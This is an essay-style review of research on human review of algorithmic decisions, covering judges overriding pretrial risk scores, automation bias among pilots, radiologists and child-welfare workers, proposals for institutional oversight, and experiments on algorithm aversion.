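Angelova and colleagues used the way a large mid-Atlantic city assigns cases to study how judges override an algorithm's pretrial recommendations. Their data cover 62 judges and 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing a court date and one for a new arrest, and a recommendation to release or detain. Judges overrode the recommendation in 18 per cent of cases. They released 54 per cent of the defendants whom the algorithm would have detained, and detained 12 per cent of those it would have released.

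By law, these judges may consider only the risk of missed court dates and new arrests. They can still disagree about how much risk to accept, so a lenient judge may override many recommendations to detain without doubting the predictions behind them. To separate leniency from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's release rate. If a judge released 80 per cent of defendants, they compared those decisions with releasing the 80 per cent who had the lowest risk scores.

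Some people in that low-scoring group had been in jail, so Angelova and colleagues had to estimate how they would have behaved if released. The court assigned judges to shifts in a way that gave them similar defendants, but the judges' release rates ranged from just above 70 per cent to over 95 per cent. Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, then extended the trend line to a release rate of 100 per cent. This gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7 per cent for all defendants. They repeated this for the defendants below each score cut-off.

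On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the version Angelova and colleagues published in 2025 also reports 90 per cent. An estimated 69 per cent of the judges would have done better by choosing whom to release at random, though that figure has a standard error of 14 points.

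The judges seem to have detained many of the wrong people. Of the 83 per cent of defendants who were released, 15.9 per cent missed court or were arrested again, more than the estimated 14.7 per cent if all defendants had been released. If both figures are right, only about 9 per cent of the detained defendants would have missed court or been arrested again. This figure is rough because an error of one percentage point in the estimate for all defendants would change it by about six points.

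### What the better judges did differently

The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. They didn't override it less often than their colleagues, and they were no more experienced. Police work was the only background characteristic that predicted skill, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. Sex, race, political affiliation and having been a prosecutor didn't predict skill.

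The better and weaker judges treated the information in the algorithm similarly but differed in how they used everything else. Angelova and colleagues modeled each group's habits using only facts that the algorithm also had, then compared the judges with the model of their own group. The better judges did better than their model, so they were probably getting something useful from other information. The weaker judges did worse than theirs, which suggests that the extra information mostly added noise to their decisions.

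For example, the weaker judges were harsher towards defendants who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. After a different defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

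As in the broken-leg case, a defendant's untreated addiction may be a good reason to depart from a score that ignores it, especially if the judge can order treatment. A recent crime by a stranger may seem like a similar reason, but it has no bearing on the defendant's risk. The evidence on what the better judges did is only suggestive, because a judge who is good at spotting risk may differ from colleagues in ways that no survey or court record captures.

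The main result is more robust. It hardly changed when Angelova and colleagues counted only new arrests, or weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society. The better judges also tended to be fairer to non-white defendants, so the weaker judges don't appear to have given up accuracy for racial fairness. Ninety-five per cent of judges did worse than a more sophisticated machine-learning model.

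Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, so differences in skill are real and lasting. But even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, the estimates of individual performance were generally too imprecise to be reliable. A court could therefore be fairly sure that some of its judges should override more freely than others, but not know which ones.

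### Giving judges a score at random

A randomised trial avoids extrapolating beyond the data. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers gave judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a score based on age and criminal history, in a random selection of cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. In each case, the judge either required cash bail or released the defendant without payment, and the PSA system recommended one or the other.

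Random assignment lets researchers compare the number of mistakes in two groups without knowing the total in either. Suppose judges without the score require bail from 250 of 1,000 defendants, and 80 of the 750 they release without bail commit an offence. Judges with the score require bail from 260 of another 1,000, and 75 of the 740 they release without bail commit an offence. Let r be the number in each thousand who would offend if released without bail. The value of r is unknown, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups.

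Without the score, judges made 80 wrongful releases and required bail from 250 people, of whom 250 − (r − 80) = 330 − r would not have offended. That makes 410 − r mistakes. With the score, they made 75 wrongful releases and required bail from 260 people, of whom 260 − (r − 75) = 335 − r would not have offended. That also makes 410 − r mistakes, so the score made no difference to accuracy, whatever the value of r. However, if unnecessary bail is half as harmful as a wrongful release, the score reduced total harm by the equivalent of 2.5 wrongful releases per thousand cases.

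In the real trial, judges agreed with the recommendation in about 70 per cent of cases when they couldn't see it and 75 per cent when they could. The score didn't significantly improve the accuracy of their decisions. An earlier analysis of preliminary data, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect, but with some signs that the score made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men it rated as risky.

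The trial had no group in which the PSA decided alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how it would have performed. They still found that the PSA alone would have made significantly more mistakes than judges about missed court dates and new violent offences, mainly by requiring bail from people who didn't need it. The break-even formula implies that more than half of the judges' overrides were right on those two measures.

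That is a low bar when the outcome is rare. If 5 per cent of the people recommended for bail would commit a violent offence, a judge who released some of them at random would be right 95 per cent of the time. But if one violent offence does 30 times as much harm as one unnecessary bail decision, the judge would have to be right 30/31 of the time, or about 97 per cent, to break even, so the random releases would do more harm than good.

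The Wisconsin judges may also have looked good because the recommendations were too strict. The PSA system recommended bail in 36 per cent of cases, while judges required it in 25 per cent. A rule can rank defendants well and still make many mistakes if its cut-off is in the wrong place. Angelova and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing judges and algorithm at equal release rates, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Judges could be worse than an algorithm at ranking defendants by risk and still be right that the county's recommendations were too strict.

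### A second trial in Utah

Judges in Utah disagreed with the same score in the opposite direction, by being stricter than it recommended. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial of the PSA in four counties, with 9,855 cases. When judges couldn't see the score, they required cash bail from about 80 per cent of the people whom the PSA would have released without bail. When they could see it, the figure fell to about 72 per cent. The score had some influence, but judges still rejected most of its recommendations to release.

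The raw outcomes can't show whether they were right to do so. In the group without the score, 9.8 per cent of the defendants whom both the judge and the PSA would have released were arrested again within two years. When the PSA would have released the defendant but the judge required bail, the figure was 14.0 per cent. The judges may have noticed something that made these people riskier. But bail may itself have changed their behaviour, for example if they lost a job while in jail, and people in jail can't commit new offences in the community.

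Imai and colleagues think a risk score leaves out half of what a judge needs to know, because it predicts what a defendant will do if released without bail but not what he will do if he has to pay bail. They divide defendants into four types, depending on what would happen under each decision.

| Type | Arrested again if released without bail? | Arrested again if given cash bail? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No |
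| Preventable | Yes | No |
| Backlash | No | Yes |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes |

A perfect risk score would rate both "preventable" and "hopeless" defendants as high risk, although bail prevents crimes only by the "preventable" ones. If a judge overrides the score and releases a "hopeless" defendant, an ordinary test counts the release as a mistake, even though bail would not have prevented the crime. Nobody can observe which type a defendant is, because each defendant gets only one of the two decisions. Imai and colleagues therefore estimate the consequences from similar cases. This method is more credible in Utah than in most places, because judges there decided from written records and the researchers obtained everything the judges had seen.

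### Hiring managers and doctors

Employers have a similar problem with missing outcomes, because they never see how rejected applicants would have performed. In a 2018 paper, Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li dealt with this by comparing managers. They studied 15 firms that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers could see an applicant's test result but were free to hire someone with a lower rating. Those who did this more often made worse hires, measured by how long the new workers stayed.

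If the managers had been good at spotting broken-leg cases, those who overrode the test most should have done at least as well as the others. This comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because managers who ignore a test may also run less pleasant workplaces. The result also differs from that of the bail study, where how often judges overrode the algorithm had no clear relationship to their skill, so a court couldn't assume that the judges who override most are the worst.

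The evidence from medicine is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite 2021 research on patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, which found that measurable differences in how patients would respond did not justify most departures from the treatment guidelines. Many doctors' decisions were no better than random. But a 2022 study found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people do. One explanation is that doctors know when a guideline doesn't fit, and act on that knowledge most freely with patients they know well. Another is that doctors overrate their own judgement, and the finding is consistent with both.

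### Combining people and AI systems

The best-known summary of laboratory evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone. They pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that tested people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The losses were in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, showed gains.

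When people were more accurate than the system, combining the two tended to do better than either alone, but when the system was more accurate, adding a person tended to make the results worse. The second pattern is the relevant one for a law that puts a person over a good rule, and the bail judges fit it. The Wisconsin judges fit the first pattern less well, because they were more accurate than the PSA by some measures but didn't improve when they could see it.

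These experiments are now old by the standards of AI research, and an average over many tasks is weak evidence about a particular system. Comparing the combination with the better of the person or the software alone is also a demanding test. A hospital that doesn't yet know whether its doctors or its software are more accurate can't choose the better one, so it might sensibly accept a combination that is slightly worse than the best.

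A review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, concludes that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, partly because judges often override them. It finds mixed results in studies comparing algorithms with people, and little evidence about when overrides help.

The scores leave plenty of room for improvement. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS. Given one defendant who goes on to misbehave and one who doesn't, the tools would rate the first as riskier 64 to 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A judge with relevant extra knowledge could improve on that, but the bail study suggests that most judges either lack such knowledge or can't tell it from noise.

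### Rationing overrides

If most people override too much, an organisation could limit each person's overrides. Suppose the bank caps its reviewer at 30 overrides per 1,000 cases, down from the 100 she made before. If she keeps the ones she is surest about, and the rule was wrong in 21 of those cases, the bank makes 850 + 21 − 9 = 862 correct decisions. That is more than the 850 from the rule alone and the 830 she achieved without a limit.

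But if her confidence is unrelated to whether she is right, only 40 per cent of the 30 overrides will correct a mistake by the rule, the same rate as before. The bank then gets 850 + 12 − 18 = 844 correct decisions. The cap has reduced the damage, but the bank would still do better without her. A cap can make a reviewer useful only if she can tell her good reasons from her weak ones.

How should someone spend a limited number of overrides? Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, answer this with a mathematical model of a caseworker who allocates housing to homeless people. The standing rule gives each place to the household in greatest need. The caseworker may give it instead to one that would benefit more, but can do so only K times in T periods. The best policy is to override when the gain is at least as large as the value of saving that override for later. If V(τ, k)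 is the expected total benefit with τ periods and k overrides left, the threshold is

V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1)

Suppose a caseworker has one override left and two days in which to use it. An override gains 4 units of benefit on half of all days and nothing on the rest, when the rule already makes the best choice. Saving it for tomorrow is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2 on average, so she should use it today if she can gain 4.

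Now suppose that the gains still average 4 on the days when an override would help, but four in five are worth 1 and one in five is worth 16. Saving the override is again worth 2, so she should let a gain of 1 pass and wait for a possible 16. With three days left, saving it is worth 3.4, so she can be even more selective.

Multiplying all the gains by 1,000 would change neither answer, because the value of waiting grows by the same factor. Pokharel and colleagues prove this for a broad class of distributions. How often the caseworker should override depends on how unequal the gains are, not how large, so high stakes alone are no reason to use up her limited overrides faster or slower. If a few cases matter far more than the rest, as when housing prevents an immediate danger, she should save her overrides for those.

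The model assumes that the caseworker knows exactly how much each override would gain and never makes a harmful one. Limiting this caseworker's overrides can only do harm, so the model shows how to work within a limit that already exists, such as a shortage of housing. The case for deliberately imposing a limit rests on evidence that real reviewers make mistakes.

Pokharel and colleagues also examined records from homelessness services in St Louis. Caseworkers there departed from the usual pattern most often on Mondays and early in the financial year. They also assigned more people to a type of housing when places in it had just become free. This looks like people managing a limited budget, but staffing and intake schedules could produce the same pattern. There was no fixed cap, so the data can't show whether one would improve decisions.

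Informal pressure can also reduce overrides without making them better. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. Misconduct rates changed little, and the judges soon went back to their usual habits. A recommendation can have a similar effect by making one choice easier to defend. If a release goes wrong, the judge has to take the blame alone unless the algorithm recommended it. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient bail decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40 per cent.

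A strict cap would also conflict with the legal idea of meaningful human review. The Spanish data protection authority lists limits on how many decisions a reviewer may dispute as a threat to the reviewer's independence. If a loan officer is allowed 30 overrides a month and has used them all when Ana applies, he can read her file and believe her about the contract but still be unable to lend to her. Her refusal would then be a solely automated decision, even though the previous applicant got a real review. The bank could avoid this by requiring a colleague to approve any overrides beyond the 30. The officer would have a reason to save his own overrides for strong cases, and he and a colleague could still approve Ana's loan.

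## Do human reviewers notice when the system is wrong?

Reviewers often miss a system's errors, even when the evidence against the system is in front of them. They do better when they have their own information about the case and already know how to decide without the system. Automation bias, or following the system against the evidence, leads to two kinds of mistake. A loan officer makes an error of commission, acting on a wrong output, if he refuses Ana a loan because her score still counts a debt she has repaid. He makes an error of omission if he approves a forged application because the software didn't flag it.

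Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that accepting a wrong output is automation bias only if the person had access to contradicting evidence, and that mistakes caused by an unreasonable workload may not count. They also distinguish a weak form, in which someone never looks at the evidence, from a strong form, in which someone sees it and follows the system anyway. More time might help an officer who never opened Ana's file, but it won't do much for one who read the receipt for her debt and still believed the score.

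### The engine that was not on fire

In the best-known experiment, *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) put pilots through a simulated engine emergency to see how electronic checklists affect decisions. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75 per cent did so although other cockpit indicators contradicted this advice. Of those using a traditional checklist, 25 per cent made the same mistake.

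These were trained pilots with working instruments, so ignorance is a poor explanation for their errors. But 25% went wrong without the automation, compared with 75% with it, so the automation accounts for only 50 percentage points. The figures also come from a simulated emergency. A clerk with ten minutes to read a paper file might do better, or might care less about getting it right.

Experience doesn't reliably help people notice when a system is wrong. In a later study by Mosier and colleagues, experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow a wrong suggestion, but wrong suggestions reduced accuracy at every level of experience.

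### Why people stop checking

Suppose a system is right in 98 of 100 cases and a proper check takes ten minutes. A reviewer would need more than eight hours, on average, to find one error. Each check that finds no error gives her another reason to trust the system, and this trust is reasonable until she reaches a type of case that the system handles badly. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) notes that vigilance declines when failures are rare.

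Psychologists disagree about whether people defer to automated systems mainly to save themselves a search or because they wrongly trust the machine to be better than they are. Jovchevski and colleagues report findings that fit both explanations. In one study, belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted compliance with wrong advice when the contrary facts were easy to see. When the facts were harder to get, attention and effort mattered more. Bias also tends to grow when a system recommends a specific action instead of only supporting the analysis, and when it doesn't show users how confident it is in each case.

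The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in 1983 that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the same operator to check the machine. She thought the operator could only judge whether the results look acceptable. A loan officer can notice that a default risk of 90 per cent is odd for someone with no debts, but has no similar reason to suspect an error if the system gives 9 per cent instead of the correct 5.

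Disagreeing with the system can also be difficult or risky for reviewers. Poland's job centres used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different amounts of help. Advisers could override it, but the EDPS report describes heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued debt notices to welfare recipients by comparing their reported income with tax records, targets rewarded staff for the number of notices, and many staff processed them without proper review. Some staff in both cases may have doubted the output but had no safe way to act on that doubt, so neither case is clearly automation bias.

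### Clinicians, police and lenders

Medical studies can directly test whether reviewers notice errors, because researchers know which advice is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggested classifications from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly. Wrong suggestions therefore led them to misread images they could otherwise often read correctly.

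Police officers have made similar mistakes outside the laboratory. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites an evaluation of live facial recognition in London, where officers judged the system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

More recently, Gaudeul and colleagues (2025), at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in human resources and credit. Some received AI recommendations and others did not. The researchers used two systems, only one of which was designed to reduce bias. According to the EDPS report, the professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. This is a problem for laws that rely on reviewers to filter out discrimination. It is less relevant to plain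 mistakes such as Ana's repaid debt, which a lender has its own reasons to correct.

Most experiments of this kind also provide little evidence about how reviewers behave after months of use. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people change with repeated use. They propose measuring several effects separately. Suppose doctors who have never had a tool diagnose 80 per cent of cases correctly, doctors using it for the first time 86 per cent, and doctors who have used it for a year 82 per cent. The immediate effect is a gain of six points, which is all that a one-afternoon trial would measure. Habituation reduces that gain by four points, leaving a lasting benefit of two. If the experienced users then lose the tool and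 score 76 per cent, they have also become four points worse at working alone.

With repeated use, reviewers may get better at noticing errors as they learn which outputs to trust. They may also tire of false alarms and start ignoring correct alerts, so data is needed to determine whether they improve or get worse.

### Child welfare workers and a faulty score

The strongest evidence that reviewers can catch errors comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff at a child welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home reached 18, the software labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker who wanted to close it needed a supervisor's approval. The county later discovered that the software had miscalculated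 some inputs, often by treating a family's past contact with public services as zero.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared recalculated scores with the scores workers had seen, using data on 11,802 reports. Workers investigated 66 per cent of the cases labelled mandatory, and 57 per cent when that label was wrong. They resisted the wrong labels somewhat, even though doing so required approval, but still followed more than half of them.

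Workers were much better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher than displayed and around 30 per cent of the others. The outcomes supported their decisions, since more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated cases in that range.

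De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute this mainly to the workers' access to information. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records in a database the fault had not affected. They had also learned the job before the score existed. It is unclear whether people hired later, who had never worked without the score, would have done as well.

The study has limits. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones. The "true" score is only what the tool would have displayed without the fault, so the comparison can't show whether workers noticed errors that the tool would have made anyway. Workers could also correct individual cases without discovering the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have detected it if the tool had shown them its inputs, though they might also have trusted those inputs and stopped checking the records.

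### Two scores for the same applicant

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on a related ability, whether reviewers can keep arbitrary differences between models from affecting the result. The researchers worked with a highly selective American university during its 2022 admissions cycle. They built two models that predicted admission about equally well and differed only in that one learned from one year of past applications and the other from two. Each model scored applicants from 1 to 10, and the scores differed for 73.2 per cent of the 19,545 applications.

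For each application, admissions officers saw a score from one of two models, chosen at random. This let the researchers vary the score without giving anyone a deliberately bad one. If officers followed the scores closely, applicants should have done better when officers saw the higher of their two scores.

Where the models disagreed, the university admitted about 4.4 per cent of applicants whose higher score was shown and 4.0 per cent of those whose lower score was shown. The difference of 0.42 percentage points was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). A larger gap between the two scores had no consistent effect either.

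Lee and colleagues conclude that the score officers saw largely did not affect their decisions. That is a reasonable reading, but with a standard error of 0.33 points, the true effect could be about one point, or a quarter of the admission rate in this group.

The experiment also can't show that officers notice errors. The researchers couldn't check whether either score was wrong, because there is no correct list of whom to admit. Officers who never looked at the score would have produced the same result, and they would have missed useful warnings as easily as misleading ones. The university used the scores to help staff direct their attention and never to admit or reject anyone automatically, so officers had little reason to rely on them. A hiring manager who sees only the top 50 of 2,000 candidates, by contrast, has to rely on the ranking.

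### Green's case against oversight rules

Green examined 41 policies, including laws, bills and guidance documents, that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" oversight. He argues that all three approaches assume people can tell when the system is wrong, an ability that most studies fail to find. Officials can satisfy a restriction on solely automated decisions with a nominal check. Discretion doesn't help if people override good advice and accept bad advice. The usual ingredients of meaningful oversight, such as explanations and instructions not to rely on the system, have worked poorly in experiments.

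His second argument, which applies regardless of how well reviewers perform, is that an oversight rule makes a weak system look safe, so an agency can adopt the system without fixing it. The agency can praise the algorithm for being more accurate than its staff and, when critics object, point to the staff as the safeguard. Austria's employment service described its algorithm as objective and precise, but also as only a "second opinion" that a person had to review.

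Green's example of misplaced blame comes from Detroit, where police arrested an innocent Black man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and the police chief said the technology hadn't failed, although he had put its error rate at 96 per cent. The department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Green thinks the responsibility lay mostly with those who had chosen to use such a system.

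He also sees a contradiction in *State v. Loomis*. If judges may use a risk score only where they would have passed the same sentence without it, the score is useless, because it can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences.

Green would replace these rules with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm for a high-stakes decision, an agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that any planned human review works. It could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved this justification. Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by police, regardless of accuracy. Where a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, he would rely mostly on the algorithm, because too much human involvement could make the results worse. Where a decision needs a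 lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, he would have people decide alone. For cases in between, he would combine the two only if research showed a benefit.

### How strong is the case?

The Allegheny study is the obvious counterexample. De-Arteaga and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from it, that the risk of such faults is a reason to keep people who can contradict the machine. Green mentions the study as an exception, but the Wisconsin bail trial, where judges made fewer mistakes than the score on some measures, is another. Together they make "people cannot do this" too strong a claim. Green's demand for evidence still holds, because nobody could have known in advance that the Allegheny workers would do well.

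Johann Laux (2023) would instead keep human overseers but assume that they may be biased, careless or too close to the organisation that employs them. He would limit their mandates in time and scope, have several people decide together, allow challenges in court, and have institutions publish the results of tests of their oversight. The EDPS report presents this "institutionalised distrust" as one way to make oversight work. It also accepts much of Green's diagnosis, which is unsurprising because the report builds on an EDPS event where he gave the keynote speech. After a failure, it recommends investigating the whole system, including the alerts, procedures and workload, and not just the human overseer.

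Institutional approval happens before the system is used on any particular person, so it can't account for facts like Ana's delivery contract. Some form of individual review is still necessary for those. The agency would also write its own justification, much as Canadian departments fill in their own impact questionnaires. Public approval is meant to correct for this, but it works only if members of the public have the time and knowledge to find the weak points in a technical report. Since the proposal covers government agencies, it would not apply to Ana's bank.

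### What might make review work

Asking reviewers to make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion has some of the best experimental support. Green cites experiments in which people who had to do this then made better use of the suggestion. If Ana's officer writes down 5 per cent and then sees 9, he has a reason to look for the cause of the gap, and he may find the repaid debt. But every case takes as long as it would without the system. An officer who predicts less well than the rule may also become attached to his own estimate and override a correct score, which makes the result worse unless most of his overrides are right.

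Planting errors for reviewers to find helps when real errors are rare. Airport security software inserts fake images of weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments and tells the screener at once whether she caught them. The EDPS report recommends doing the same for other kinds of oversight, though it gives no figures for how much detection improves. A bank could add invented applications containing a known mistake, such as an income with an extra zero. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50, her true detection rate for errors like these is probably between 67 and 89 per cent. This may overstate how well she detects real errors, because the ones a bank thinks of planting may be easier to spot than the ones it has overlooked. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) says that the exercise must not affect real people or disrupt the reviewers' work.

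Reviewers need more time per case, but time alone doesn't guarantee that they will notice errors. Time pressure worsens automation bias in aviation, and the Allegheny workers could not have corrected the scores without time to open the records. The EDPS checklist suggests a maximum workload per shift and no other duties during review. No study cited here shows how many minutes are enough, and extra time doesn't help an officer whose file contains only the score.

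The evidence is mixed on whether explanations help people notice errors. Jacobs and colleagues (2021) gave 220 clinicians descriptions of patients with depression and asked them to choose a treatment. The clinicians chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. Green cites other experiments in which explanations increased trust in wrong outputs, even when the explanations had no connection with how the algorithm worked. But Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), cited in the EDPS report, found that explanations can reduce overreliance when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and people have something to gain from being right.

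These results may differ because some explanations give the reviewer something to check and others don't. If the explanation is "Your score reflects an open debt of 4,000 euros," Ana's officer can check the debt with the other lender. "Your score reflects your overall financial profile" contains nothing specific to check and only makes the refusal sound considered.

The EDPS report recommends displaying a confidence score with each output, which should help reviewers decide where to spend their time. But the score reflects only the uncertainty left by the system's data, so it can show complete confidence even when an input is wrong, as when Allegheny's software treated a family's history as zero. Reviewers who check only the low-confidence cases would miss these errors.

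A second reviewer can catch errors the first one missed. If each independently misses 30 per cent of errors, both miss 9 per cent. Their misses are unlikely to be independent if both see the same score, or if the second sees the first one's approval, so the EDPS report describes a version where two people assess a case without knowing each other's decision. Training reviewers on the system's past failures also reduces automation bias, but Green notes that it has not eliminated the bias.

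Organisations should not use any of these measures to compensate for a bad system. Under the EDPS checklist, an organisation whose system needs frequent human intervention to work properly should fix the underlying problems before putting it into use.

### What override rates show

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. An external audit found that officers followed its assessment in 95 per cent of cases. That figure alone doesn't show whether officers notice the system's errors, because careful officers would also agree with a good system most of the time.

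Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. Four reviewers could produce the following results.

| Reviewer | Overrides | Errors corrected | Right decisions reversed | Right decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 950 |
| Checks carefully | 50 | 40 | 10 | 980 |
| Overrides at random | 50 | 3 | 47 | 906 |
| Distrusts the system | 200 | 45 | 155 | 840 |

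The careful reviewer and the random one both override 5 per cent of decisions, but the careful reviewer adds 30 correct decisions while the random one loses 44. The reviewer who distrusts the system catches the most errors but also does the most damage. A high override rate can also mean that a reviewer is doing good work on a bad system. If 300 of the 1,000 decisions were wrong, a reviewer who overrode 200 and was right about 160 of them would raise the number of correct decisions from 700 to 820.

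Green points out that European and British guidance treats reviewers' very frequent agreement with a system as a sign that the decision is really automated. If a bank responds by setting a target for overrides, its officers have a reason to override a few cases a week regardless of merit. If the override rate climbs, the bank has to explain why it uses a system its own staff so often reject.

Logs are more useful when they record the reviewer's judgment from before she saw the output. The bank can then count how often reviewers changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the score, and how often they did the reverse. It also has to examine the cases in which the reviewer agreed with the system, because those contain the missed errors. The EDPS checklist gives 10 per cent as an example of a share of logs to audit. At that rate, an auditor would reread 95 of the 950 decisions that the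 careful reviewer in the table left alone, and could expect to find one of her ten missed errors.

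## Why do people resist automated decisions in some fields but accept fixed clinical scores?

People are more likely to reject an algorithm when they have seen it make mistakes, when the alternative is their own judgement, or when they think it ignores something particular about them. They seem to resist clinical scores much less, probably in part because a doctor usually decides what to do with the result. But the contrast is weaker than it looks, because many doctors don't use scores they know, patients can think less of a doctor who relies on a decision aid, and in some experiments people prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's.

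Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer a human forecaster or decision-maker to an algorithm that performs at least as well. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, point out that some researchers also use the term when nobody knows which is better, or even when the human is better, and in those cases preferring a person may be sensible. The most useful experiments are therefore those in which people could tell that the algorithm was better and still rejected it.

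### Losing trust after seeing mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested whether people abandon a good model once they see it err. In their first study, 361 people played an admissions officer and predicted how real business students had ranked in their class. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Some participants first practised on 15 students and saw their own errors. Others saw the model's errors, both sets of errors, or neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on the next ten students, earning $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual rank.

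People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it, even if they had seen it outperform them. The model's forecasts would have earned them $1.78 on average, and their own $1.38. The same thing happened when people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, and when the task was ranking American states by airline passengers, where people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Across all five studies, 83 per cent of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better.

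Some loss of trust was reasonable, because the researchers had described the model as sophisticated and the work of thoughtful analysts, and participants then saw it miss by about 23 percentiles on average. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. But betting instead on a forecaster who missed by about 27 percentiles was a mistake. Seeing their own errors didn't significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves.

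People also turned down the model more often when the task seemed easier. In one study, participants who earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth were more confident in their own forecasts, and less likely to choose the model, than participants with stricter payment rules. A loan officer who finds most applications straightforward may reject a good scoring model for the same reason.

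### A little control goes a long way

The same researchers later found that people resisted a model less when they could change its forecasts, even within limits. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to predict school students' results on a maths test. They told participants that a model was available and that its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32 per cent chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76 per cent chose it, and 73 per cent did when they could overrule 10 of its 20 forecasts.

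A second study, with 816 people, reduced the permitted adjustment. When participants could not adjust the model's forecasts, 47 per cent chose to use it. The share was 71 per cent when they could adjust forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 71 per cent with a limit of 5 and 68 per cent with a limit of 2. An adjustment of two percentiles hardly matters for a model that misses by 17.5, but allowing it led more people to choose the model. Participants who could adjust the model also made smaller errors, because more of them used it. In a third study, people who could modify the forecasts were more satisfied with the process and more likely to choose an algorithm again.

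A bank could use this to persuade its staff to accept a scoring rule. But people can be satisfied with far less control than the law requires for meaningful human review. If Ana's loan officer could adjust her estimated risk of default by half a percentage point, he might like the rule better, but he could only lower the estimate from 9 per cent to 8.5, and the bank would still refuse her. The experiments tested the people making forecasts, so they don't show that Ana would feel better about a refusal because an officer could have adjusted her estimate slightly.

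### When people prefer the algorithm

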